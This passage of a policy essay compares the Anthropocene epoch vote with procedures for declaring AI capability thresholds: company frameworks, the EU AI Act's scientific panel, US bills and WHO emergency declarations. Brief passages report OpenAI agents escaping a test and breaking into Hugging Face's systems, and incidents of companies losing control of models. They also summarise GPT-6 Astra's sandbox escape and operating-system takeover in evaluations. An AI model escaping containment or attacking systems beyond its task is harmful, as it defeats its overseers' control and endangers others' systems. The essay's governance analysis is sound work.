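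The charge is much weaker as an argument against the proposal itself. The plutonium is in the mud whatever the AWG's aims were, and SQS members told Damianos that the proposal was scientifically sound. Politics might have influenced the choice of rank, since a new epoch would attract much more publicity than a new stage. Gibbard and others had suggested making the Anthropocene a stage within the Holocene, which would have given the boundary official standing without ending the epoch. Rull reports that AWG members were reluctant to consider this and that Jan Zalasiewicz, the group's first chair, said there was no plan B. But the AWG had a scientific reason for refusing, because the recent changes are larger than those that separate the Holocene's existing stages. Nothing in the record shows that this reason was a pretext.

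The AWG's supporters questioned motives too. Oreskes suggested after the vote that the SQS had not decided on scientific grounds, and Waters and colleagues mention that one member who voted against the proposal does not accept that people are driving present climate change. Such accusations are almost impossible to settle. An AI panel should expect more of them, because many people would see a vote on AGI as a judgment of the company that built the system.

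### The ballot

By early 2024 Zalasiewicz chaired the SQS, and Martin Head, another AWG member, was one of its two vice-chairs. IUGS says both withdrew from running the vote over a possible conflict of interest. The other two officers, Liping Zhou and Adele Bertini, organised it and planned 30 days of discussion and 30 days of voting. When Zalasiewicz and Head objected that this was too short, Zhou and Bertini extended the discussion from late December to the end of January. Voting opened in the first days of February, despite further objections, and closed on 4 March.

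IUGS reports 4 votes in favour, 12 against and 3 abstentions. Three members did not vote, including Zalasiewicz and Head. Damianos writes that a perceived conflict of interest barred those two from voting, but Waters and colleagues, who include both men, say the two refused to vote because they considered the vote illegitimate.

Damianos also quotes the internal ballot receipt, which records two abstentions, not three. *Proposal to mark a new chapter in Earth’s history rejected, scientists say*, a CNN report by Hunt, quotes Gibbard describing a rejection "by a 66% vote". That fits the ballot receipt, since 12 votes against is two-thirds of 18 but only 63% of 19.

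The proposal needed 60% and received between 21% and 25%, depending on how one treats the abstentions, so the difference did not affect the outcome. Even if everyone who abstained or stayed away had voted in favour, it would have had 10 votes out of 22, or 45%. The AWG had backed the idea of a formal unit by 29 to 4, so the two bodies reached nearly opposite results from much the same evidence. This is probably partly because people who doubt an idea are less likely to spend a decade in a group developing it. Gibbard, who had started the AWG, argued against the proposal from outside the group.

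### Which complaints stand up

On 6 March Zalasiewicz sent SQS members a report declaring the vote null and void. Angus, who supports the AWG, reprints it in full. The report's complaints vary widely in strength, and readers can check several against the statutes of the International Commission on Stratigraphy.

Zalasiewicz first argued that the officers had split two to two on whether to hold the vote, and that he should have had the final say because the statutes call the chair the "leader" of the subcommission. This argument fails because the statutes give the chair no casting vote and make the secretary, Bertini, responsible for organising votes.

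Zalasiewicz's complaint about eligibility is much stronger. He wrote that 16 members had taken part, presumably not counting abstentions, and that 11 of them had passed the twelve-year limit for voting members, most by a good margin. He described the rule correctly, and neither ICS nor IUGS publicly disputed his figures.

This is also the only complaint that could have changed the result. Excluding those 11 votes leaves five. Zalasiewicz did not say how the 11 had voted, so the other five could have split anywhere from four to one in favour to unanimously against. Either way, five voters would fall far short of the 60% quorum. He proposed replacing the members who had served too long and then voting again.

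There are reasons to doubt that the ballot was void. The statutes say that members who campaign during a ballot lose their votes, but they do not say whether a vote counts if the member's term has expired. If votes by members with expired terms don't count, any other decisions these members made after their terms ended are open to the same challenge. The SQS's officers elect its new members, so Zalasiewicz shared responsibility for the problem. According to the IUGS, he and Head objected before the ballot to the lack of time and the missing evidence, but not to who was voting.

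The limit also applies to working groups. Zalasiewicz had been in the AWG since 2009 and is on its list of voting members, so a strict reading would seem to bar him from its votes on the site, which ended in 2023. ICS had also let the AWG run for 14 years, though under the statutes a working group should finish in eight. ICS seems to have been lax about time limits in general, which benefited both sides. This makes deliberate rigging less likely, but it isn't grounds for treating the 11 members as eligible.

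The complaint about time is partly justified. The statutes require discussion to "run its course" before the ballots go out, but they set no minimum length. IUGS's dates imply about two months of discussion, over the new year holidays. Kim Cohen, an SQS member who voted in favour, told CNN that it lasted six weeks. IUGS replied that geologists had been debating the proposal in print and at conferences for years. They had debated the idea for that long, but not the 191-page document.

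Head told Eos that the AWG could not make the customary revisions to its proposal after the discussion, so important new results were left out. IUGS confirms that the voters declined to wait for these results. The results probably would not have made much difference, because more data from Crawford Lake could not have changed how short the proposed Anthropocene was.

Zalasiewicz also objected that ICS had told voters to disregard the parts of the proposal about the three supporting sites. Head and colleagues' 2023 paper on such sites allows geologists to propose them together with a GSSP. ICS and IUGS did not answer this objection in their public statements. Leaving the sites out weakened the AWG's case that its marker worked worldwide, but voters could still decide on the epoch itself.

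Another complaint was that senior members had announced how they would vote before any real discussion. This may have been rude, but the ban on influencing other voters begins only when the ballots go out. The AWG's leaders came closer to breaking it. On 9 February, during the vote, Waters, Zalasiewicz, Head and Simon Turner, the group's secretary, published an article in The Conversation on what the Anthropocene's critics overlook and why it should be an epoch. They wrote it for the public and did not send it to voters, so they may not have broken the rule, but any voter could read it.

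The record supports the complaint that the press heard first. The New York Times reported the result on 5 March, the day after voting closed and before anyone had formally notified the AWG's officers. Hunt quotes Harper, who as ICS chair would have had to handle the next stage, as saying that he had not been officially informed either. The statutes contain no rule about this, and the leak could not have changed votes already cast, but it meant that the public heard a final answer before anyone could challenge it.

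The last complaint is that the voters never saw a warning about the process. Zalasiewicz wrote that the Commission on Geoethics, which IUGS had created in 2023, sent the union's president, John Ludden, a report on the affair on 19 January, about two weeks before voting opened. By his summary, the commission found that the AWG had suffered from conflicts of interest and faced tougher standards than other groups. It called the whole process dysfunctional and recommended suspending any vote, though it had not examined whether the vote was valid. Zalasiewicz received the report only on 5 March, after the result was out.

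Zalasiewicz is an interested party, and his account contains at least one slip. He dated the IUGS executive's meeting on the report to 26–28 February, but the minutes of its open session, *79th Executive Committee Meeting* (IUGS, 2024), give 19–20 February. On either date members were still voting, so the executive could have stopped the ballot. By his account, it chose not to follow most of the report's recommendations. Ludden later confirmed to IUGS's council that the executive and the geoethics body had reviewed the process, but did not say what they found. If Zalasiewicz's summary is accurate, withholding the report was a serious failure, whether or not it broke a written rule.

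### How ICS and IUGS answered

The ICS executive recognised the vote as valid. Fifteen of the 17 subcommission chairs then voted to support that decision, while one abstained and one was set aside for a conflict of interest. They ruled only on the ballot's validity, because a proposal that fails in a subcommission goes no further. On 20 March IUGS announced that the rejection stood. In its annual report, the International Commission on Stratigraphy (2024) treats the AWG as automatically dissolved because the group had completed its task.

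IUGS defended the people involved more than the procedure. It wrote that Zhou and Bertini had acted with complete integrity and within the statutes, that the voters were geologists of the highest calibre, and that Zalasiewicz and Head had begun a "campaign" against the result. It did not mention the twelve-year limit. The voters' expertise is a good reason to respect their opinion of the Anthropocene, but it does not affect whether their terms had expired.

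The appeal was not independent either. Gibbard, who had argued publicly against the epoch and voted against it in the SQS, was secretary general of ICS, which made him one of the three voting officers on its executive. Finney held the same post at IUGS. Waters and colleagues point out that the statutes contain no rule on conflicts of interest, so it is unclear why Zalasiewicz and Head had to step back from running the ballot while Gibbard kept his roles. The rejection probably reflects what most specialists in the period thought, given how far the proposal fell short. But ICS could have removed most of the doubt by filling the expired seats and holding the vote again. This would have added a few months to a process that had already lasted nearly fifteen years.

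## The case for an early declaration by those who must act

People who favour early declaration argue that waiting is dangerous. If a laboratory already has a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, an intruder could steal it, or an employee misuse it, while a panel was still discussing the evidence. They want whoever runs the system to declare that the threshold has been crossed when they suspect it has, without waiting for proof. A ship's captain may likewise order an evacuation without proof that the ship will sink, if he isn't satisfied that it will stay afloat.

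Early declaration resolves doubt in favour of precautions, whereas geologists keep the existing boundary unless a proposal wins 60% of the vote. The executives who run the system also see the first test results and can order a pause the same day.

Declaring a threshold crossed because nobody can rule it out makes much more sense for danger levels than for AGI. Announcing AGI on that basis would be absurd, since the announcement would protect no one.

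### Who decides at the three companies

Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft a *Risk Report*, which the company publishes every three to six months. Colleagues criticise the draft, and outside experts usually do too. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next.

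The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rival models pose similar risks anyway. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review. The policy requires one only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic publishes the reports with redactions, and at least 200 employees see the full text.

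OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the advisory role to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company. The group reviews separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model at the "high" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "critical" level also needs them during development. The company publishes its findings with each major model.

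Google DeepMind sets *Critical Capability Levels* and runs "early-warning evaluations" to detect when a model is approaching one. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms and policies, the company cannot release a model widely until an internal governance body approves a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risks are acceptable.

None of the three procedures gives anyone outside the company a vote. Anthropic's trust comes closest, but its consent is needed only in the one situation described above.

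All three companies have changed their rules since 2025. Anthropic's earlier policies tied each threshold to a fixed package of protections called an AI Safety Level (ASL). In February 2026 it replaced most of this system with the reports and withdrew its unilateral commitment to pause. In the current version, Anthropic concedes that it cannot specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Google DeepMind moved towards earlier warning in April 2026 by adding *Tracked Capability Levels*. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these require assessment and precautions once a risk becomes significant but before it reaches the critical level.

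OpenAI made its main change in April 2025. It had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again because the models it was developing needed a broader approach.

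### Warnings about biology

A model crosses the threshold that Anthropic's ASL-3 protections now cover if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The protections include tighter security, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and *classifiers*, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges.

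OpenAI's "high" level for biology is similar. A model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. In June 2025, the company's executives warned that coming models would soon reach this level (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI described the safeguards it was preparing at the same time, before it knew that any of its models had reached that level.

OpenAI was still relying on precaution when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes four tests of whether a model can supply the practical laboratory knowledge that novices lack. For each test, OpenAI had chosen a score that would suggest high capability.

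| Test | Score suggesting high capability | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The last column matters because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a model that refuses may still know the answer. Counting every refusal as a success gives an upper limit on what Astra can do. On the tacit knowledge test, this moved Astra's score from well below the line to well above it.

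Astra therefore passed three of the four tests. OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as high, and added that laboratory studies with real novices might eventually change this conclusion. With this wording, the company committed to the safeguards without claiming that Astra can help a novice build a weapon.

### The Astra cyber decision

OpenAI's handling of Astra's cyber abilities shows the whole sequence, from suspicion to finding. A model reaches the critical level if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

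On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded it could not rule this out. It announced the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it could act on its own. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration it would delay the release.

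OpenAI made a firm finding 25 days later, on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced "cannot rule out" with "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". The company had gathered better evidence in the meantime. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into attacks, but it might have seen some of those flaws in training. In one task it failed with the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

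OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

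The outside evidence was less clear. In tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluated Astra for OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and the examples it detailed were one browser and one operating system. A panel that demanded proof might reasonably have sent the finding back for more work.

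That is a good argument for acting in two steps. The August statement needed only a reasonable suspicion, so precautions could begin before anyone settled how many systems count as "many". If the September finding was premature, the downside was some unnecessary restrictions on a model that was, by any interpretation, much better at attacking software than its predecessor.

### The company marks its own work

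The most obvious objection is that the company judges itself and profits from the release. An executive with the power to declare early could also choose not to declare at all, and outsiders would see only the tests the company chose to publish. A company can also weaken the team that does the assessment. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the month before the Astra announcement. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

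Supporters can answer that in the Astra case the company ruled against its own commercial interest. It delayed a major product and published the reason. They can also point out that nobody else could have acted as fast, because nobody else had the results.

The reply works when a company declares a crossing, but the worrying cases are those where it decides that a model is below the threshold, which outsiders are much less likely to notice. Anthropic's policy provides some protection. Hundreds of employees can read the full report and complain anonymously, and about once a year a third party checks whether the company followed its own procedure, though not whether its conclusions were right. A better arrangement would let the company declare a crossing on its own but require outside agreement before it could rule one out.

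### Tests that run out

A test stops being useful for this purpose once every new model passes it. OpenAI has therefore retired the two tests it used to identify high cyber capability, and it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table. With fewer useful tests, the decision depends more on the judgement of the people making it.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated AI research. But it acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The evaluation group METR has since disagreed with Anthropic about how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

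People who favour early declaration think the difficulty of measuring an ability supports their case. If nobody can measure it well, a rule that requires a clear measurement will take effect too late, whereas a rule based on doubt can still be applied. But soon no test will be able to rule out a dangerous ability. Every new model from every leading company will then count as over the line, and the declaration will no longer distinguish one model from another.

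Replacement tests help only if someone can say what score would be alarming. OpenAI introduced three new tests for the critical level in biology, based on unpublished laboratory data, and wrote of each that "setting an indicative threshold for this task is difficult". It set provisional thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short of all three. The survey resembled the geologists' process on a small scale, since it asked specialists where to set the thresholds, but the specialists had no power to insist on different ones.

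### Declarations that cost little

A company might also declare a crossing because doing so makes its product sound powerful. If the declaration has no downside for the company, it is weak evidence that the company believes the threshold has been crossed. At OpenAI, for example, the high-risk label no longer blocks a sale.

The Astra declaration placed a significant burden on OpenAI. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run, and monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Some of this was a response to a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, so it is hard to say how much of the burden came from the declaration itself.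 But on 7 August OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, specifically because the model might be critical.

The new safeguards also burdened customers. OpenAI warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

Astra was on sale within four weeks of the first warning. Someone who suspects the warning was publicity will take the timing as evidence, while OpenAI would say that the safeguards were ready. Readers can't tell from the declaration which is right, because OpenAI both made it and decided when the precautions were good enough.

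## The case for a finding by a public authority

When OpenAI declared in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached its critical cyber level, the declaration bound only OpenAI. A rival with an equally capable model could have carried on as before, and if OpenAI had stayed silent, nobody outside the company could have made the finding for it. People who want a public authority to decide point to these limits, because a declaration needs the force of law to restrict other companies or stop a sale that the seller wants to make.

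To make a trustworthy finding, a public authority needs access to the evidence, including the model itself, as well as legal power. It has to give reasons, so that the company knows what to answer. The company must also be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the decision. Geologists lacked this safeguard in the Anthropocene dispute, where an open opponent of the proposal sat on the executive that recognised the ballot as valid.

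### How the EU classifies a model

The European Union's AI Act contains the most developed procedure of this kind. It creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose providers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under Article 51, a model belongs to the class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises as the technology improves.

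Regulators would struggle to apply that definition on its own, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Training compute is a crude guide to ability, but a provider can work it out before training ends and without running any tests. The Commission can amend the figure as methods and chips improve.

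Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. Those arguments must rest on the model's capabilities, according to a summary of the Commission's guidelines in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission finds them too weak, the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk. Doubt therefore counts against the provider, as it does when a company declares early, but here legislators chose this rule, and it applies to every provider in the EU market.

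The Commission can also *designate* a model that its provider never notified or that used less compute. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists them, starting with the number of parameters, the data and the compute, followed by what the model can do and how many people use it. The Commission has indicated that autonomy or the use of tools could be decisive for models that underlie AI agents, so a fairly small model could enter the class because of how it behaves.

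A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, and again six months after a refusal. These waits are much shorter than the geologists' ten years. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date.

### The scientific panel

Article 68 of the Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel's strongest power is to issue a *qualified alert*, a formal warning to the AI Office, which is the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Article 90 lets the panel issue an alert when it has only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

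The Commission's rules for the panel, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), require a simple majority of all members to approve an alert, which is 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, require the provider to act, or close the alert. If it first asks the panel for more detail, the two weeks start when it receives a complete answer. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

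If a third of its members agree, the panel can ask the Commission to obtain documents from a company. The AI Office may refuse if it thinks the request is unnecessary or disproportionate. The experts can raise suspicions on their own initiative, but they depend on officials for much of the evidence that would confirm them.

In June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 members to the panel for renewable two-year terms. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists them all, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and Miles Brundage, who wrote the ten tasks with Gary Marcus. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Members may not work for an AI provider or hold a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. At least four-fifths must come from countries in the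 EU or the European Free Trade Association.

The panel has so far mainly given advice. On 9 October it held a special meeting about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. Neither of the Commission's accounts mentions an alert or a designation. This is unsurprising for a panel less than six months old, but it means nobody has yet tried the procedure on a hard case.

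It would also address a different question from the one Astra raised. Any frontier model is likely to meet the definition of systemic risk, so its place on the list would not show whether it could break into well-protected networks. An alert about a concrete risk would come closer to answering that question. But the Act does not set the level of cyber or biological ability at which the panel should issue an alert, so its members would have to agree on a level while examining a particular company's model.

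A provider can challenge a designation in the EU's General Court, as it can other Commission decisions addressed to it. Before going to court, it has fewer protections than a company facing a fine. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a company facing a fine has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings and a right to see the file. The regulation's rules cover evaluations and fines but not designation, even though many of the duties depend on it.

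### Four American bills and one order

Members of the US Congress proposed several rival procedures in 2026, but none had become law by early December. Three of the proposals would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by Transformer, a news site about AI policy. They differ in who would examine a model and when.

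Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Licensed private organisations would assess whether each very large developer had an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk, and an auditor would check that the developer followed it. The Commerce Department would step in only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Most judgements under the Act would therefore be about a company's plan, with a public official ruling on the model itself only in an emergency.

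The bill gave that role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that most of the bill depended on this position, yet a single line in the definitions section created it. Trahan has since revised the bill, but Transformer reports that it still sets no binding federal safety standards, which leaves open what an official would measure a model against.

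Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model. That would reverse the default, because a release would wait until the regulator decided. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Of the three proposals, it best addresses the problem of evidence, because the evaluators could watch tests as they happened instead of relying on a report.

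The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system that has one of a list of "precursor" traits. Legislators would thus set the markers themselves in the statute. Developers would have notice of the rule, but someone would still have to decide whether a given model had a listed trait, and Congress would have to amend the law if a trait turned out to be a poor sign of superintelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI systems already in use. If so, the industry has already crossed the bill's threshold, and models on sale now would need a finding.

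The government has acted without any of these procedures. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order issued in June had called for a voluntary framework for government access to new models and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

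The June action shows that a government can move fast and that a company will comply. But the department had only legal power, and lacked the other features that would make its finding worth trusting. It had not published a capability threshold that the models were supposed to have crossed, or a procedure for deciding whether they had. Other developers could not tell which of their own models might be withdrawn next, and the public could not judge whether the department was right to withdraw the models or to let them return.

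### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

Health officials and AI regulators face much the same problem. Their evidence is incomplete, the harm may be growing, and raising the alarm has drawbacks. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty revised in 2005, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response.

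The Director-General first convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts and invites the affected countries to present their views. The Director-General then makes the decision, and must weigh the committee's advice, the countries' information, the scientific evidence and the risk of spread. Any resulting recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them.

The 2022 mpox outbreak strained this division of labour. In June, when there were about 3,000 cases, the committee advised against declaring an emergency. When it met again on 21 July, countries had reported about 14,500. Nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it. Two days later the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency against the majority's view, saying he had acted as a tie-breaker.

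WHO published the arguments on both sides. Opponents pointed out that the disease was rarely severe, that most cases were in a dozen countries, and that a declaration might stigmatise men who have sex with men, among whom it was mainly spreading. Supporters thought the outbreak met the written criteria and expected more waves of infection. WHO ended the emergency in May 2023, after cases had fallen steeply. Each side could claim to have been right, because the declaration might have worked or might have been unnecessary.

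The mpox proposal had 40% support, so it would have failed under the geologists' 60% rule. WHO's arrangement is better for deciding whether a danger level has been reached, because a worried minority can still persuade someone who has the power to act. It also makes one person responsible for the decision, whereas no individual answers for a committee's vote. The drawback is that the outcome depends heavily on who holds the office. A more timid Director-General could just as lawfully have ignored a committee that voted nine to six in favour.

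The European Commission could already do what Tedros did, since it may designate a model without an alert from its panel. The two bodies differ more in what can follow, because WHO can only recommend measures to governments, while the AI Office can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it.

### Slow law, political pressure and secrecy

Critics' first objection to public authorities is often that they are slow. The Commission's enforcement powers over advanced models began on 2 August 2026, two years after the AI Act entered into force. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra. In February the Commission had given low priority to further rules on the criteria for designation, according to an internal document reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The American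 bills would also start slowly, with most of the SAFE AI Act's measures taking 18 months to begin.

Much of this delay comes from setting up an authority, so it need not recur with each finding. WHO made its finding two days after the mpox meeting. The AI Office has two weeks to handle a complete alert, and the July 2026 regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. Legislators could therefore answer the objection by setting up the body and its tests before they are needed, which a geological procedure for AI would also require.

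Staffing is harder to fix by law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on a policy blueprint, argues that mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would constrain companies only as far as the centre's capacity allows. Partly for this reason, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want private assessors, which they call "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), about an earlier draft. The Institute replies that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government assessors could be faster as well as more independent. That seems right while the number of laboratories stays small, if the government can hire people who understand the models.

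Laws can also fall behind events. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI told European regulators. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required the company to report this incident but may not cover future ones. Herbosch sits on the scientific panel. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also describes doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Commission can amend the compute figure and the designation criteria itself, but closing a gap in the Act's scope would take new legislation.

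Political pressure is a more serious problem because a better timetable would not fix it. In 2015 the Associated Press reported from internal documents that WHO officials had delayed declaring an Ebola emergency the year before, partly because they feared angering the African countries involved and hurting their economies. The Commission also has reasons to hesitate. Most of the companies it would be restricting are American, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the Commission's efforts to bring the United States into a global agreement on AI. A government could also use a finding to punish a company it disliked.

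Giving the decision to an official replaces the company's commercial interest with a political one, which is an improvement only if people can see the official's reasons. Publishing the experts' advice helps a great deal. After the WHO's mpox decision, anyone could compare the committee's advice with what Tedros, the director-general, did.

The European rules are weaker on this point than they should be. The AI Office must give reasons if it refuses the panel's request for information, but the 2025 regulation does not require it to give reasons when it closes an alert. If thirty-one experts warned that a model was dangerous, officials could drop the matter without explaining why. Requiring the Office to reply to every alert in writing, and to publish whatever part of the reply was safe to release, would make quiet political interference much harder.

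Governments also keep a great deal secret. The FRONTIER Act would exempt assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the July bill. In early November The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to begin with private "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if the dialogues fail. An outsider might learn less from any of these than from the system card OpenAI published for Astra.

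Some of the secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed account of how a model broke into an operating system would help attackers. But an authority can examine evidence that is kept from the public. The July 2026 regulation lets the Commission demand the same access to a model that the provider's own employees have, and make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the Commission's evaluators were testing. In proceedings over fines, named outside lawyers and technical experts can read most of the file without redactions, as long as they don't share what they read with the company that hired them. A similar arrangement for designations would let a company contest the evidence without making public the details that would help attackers.

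None of this helps if the authority does not use its access. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose supporters, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, warn that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much compute a company used and how its models scored. Until it does, a public finding may do little more than make a company's own finding official.

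## The case against declaring any single line

Supporters of a geological procedure, early declaration by companies, and public findings disagree about who should declare a threshold, but they all assume that there is one worth declaring. Others argue that there isn't, because AI abilities grow gradually and unevenly. A declaration would present a gradual change as a sudden one, and people might then plan around the wrong date. Several opponents of the Anthropocene epoch made much the same argument about human influence on the planet.

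### The Anthropocene as an event

In 2021, *A practical solution*, by Gibbard, Bauer and colleagues, proposed that geologists treat the Anthropocene as an event rather than an epoch. An epoch needs a start, because the previous epoch has to end there. An event is something that happened and left traces in the rocks. It can last from seconds to millions of years and be local or global, according to the University of Maine's *Gill co-authors report arguing Anthropocene should be a geological event*.

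Geologists recognise some events without formally declaring them in the time scale, according to The Breakthrough Institute's *Moving On from the Anthropocene*. One example is the Great Oxidation Event, when oxygen built up in the atmosphere more than two billion years ago. Such events don't need a golden spike or a vote, and two researchers who disagree by millions of years about when oxygen began to rise can still use the same name.

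Gibbard, Michael Walker and their colleagues thought that a precise start date would make the word "Anthropocene" far less useful outside geology. If the Anthropocene began in 1952, an archaeologist who studies early farming would find that none of that farming belonged to it. *The Anthropocene as an Event, not an Epoch* (2022) argued that an event could include changes that began at different times in different places, along with their social causes. Some scholars would take it back to the first use of fire, 300,000 or 400,000 years ago. Gibbard and his colleagues did not oppose boundaries in general, and Walker had led the team that defined the start of the Holocene.

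The AWG replied that "event" was the wrong word for the long and uneven history of human influence. Waters and other members of the group (2022) called that history an "episode" and kept "event" for something briefer. Within the episode they identified a cluster of signals that appeared almost simultaneously around the world in the mid-20th century, and they argued that such a cluster is a good guide for a formal boundary.

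The Anthropocene Working Group's case against the word "event" is weak, since the Great Oxidation Event was very long. But the group was right that geologists could have recognized both a long episode and a formal epoch within it. The better argument for calling the Anthropocene an event is that a formal line would have added little. Nobody's duties depended on the date, and people have kept using the word "Anthropocene" since the subcommission voted down the epoch.

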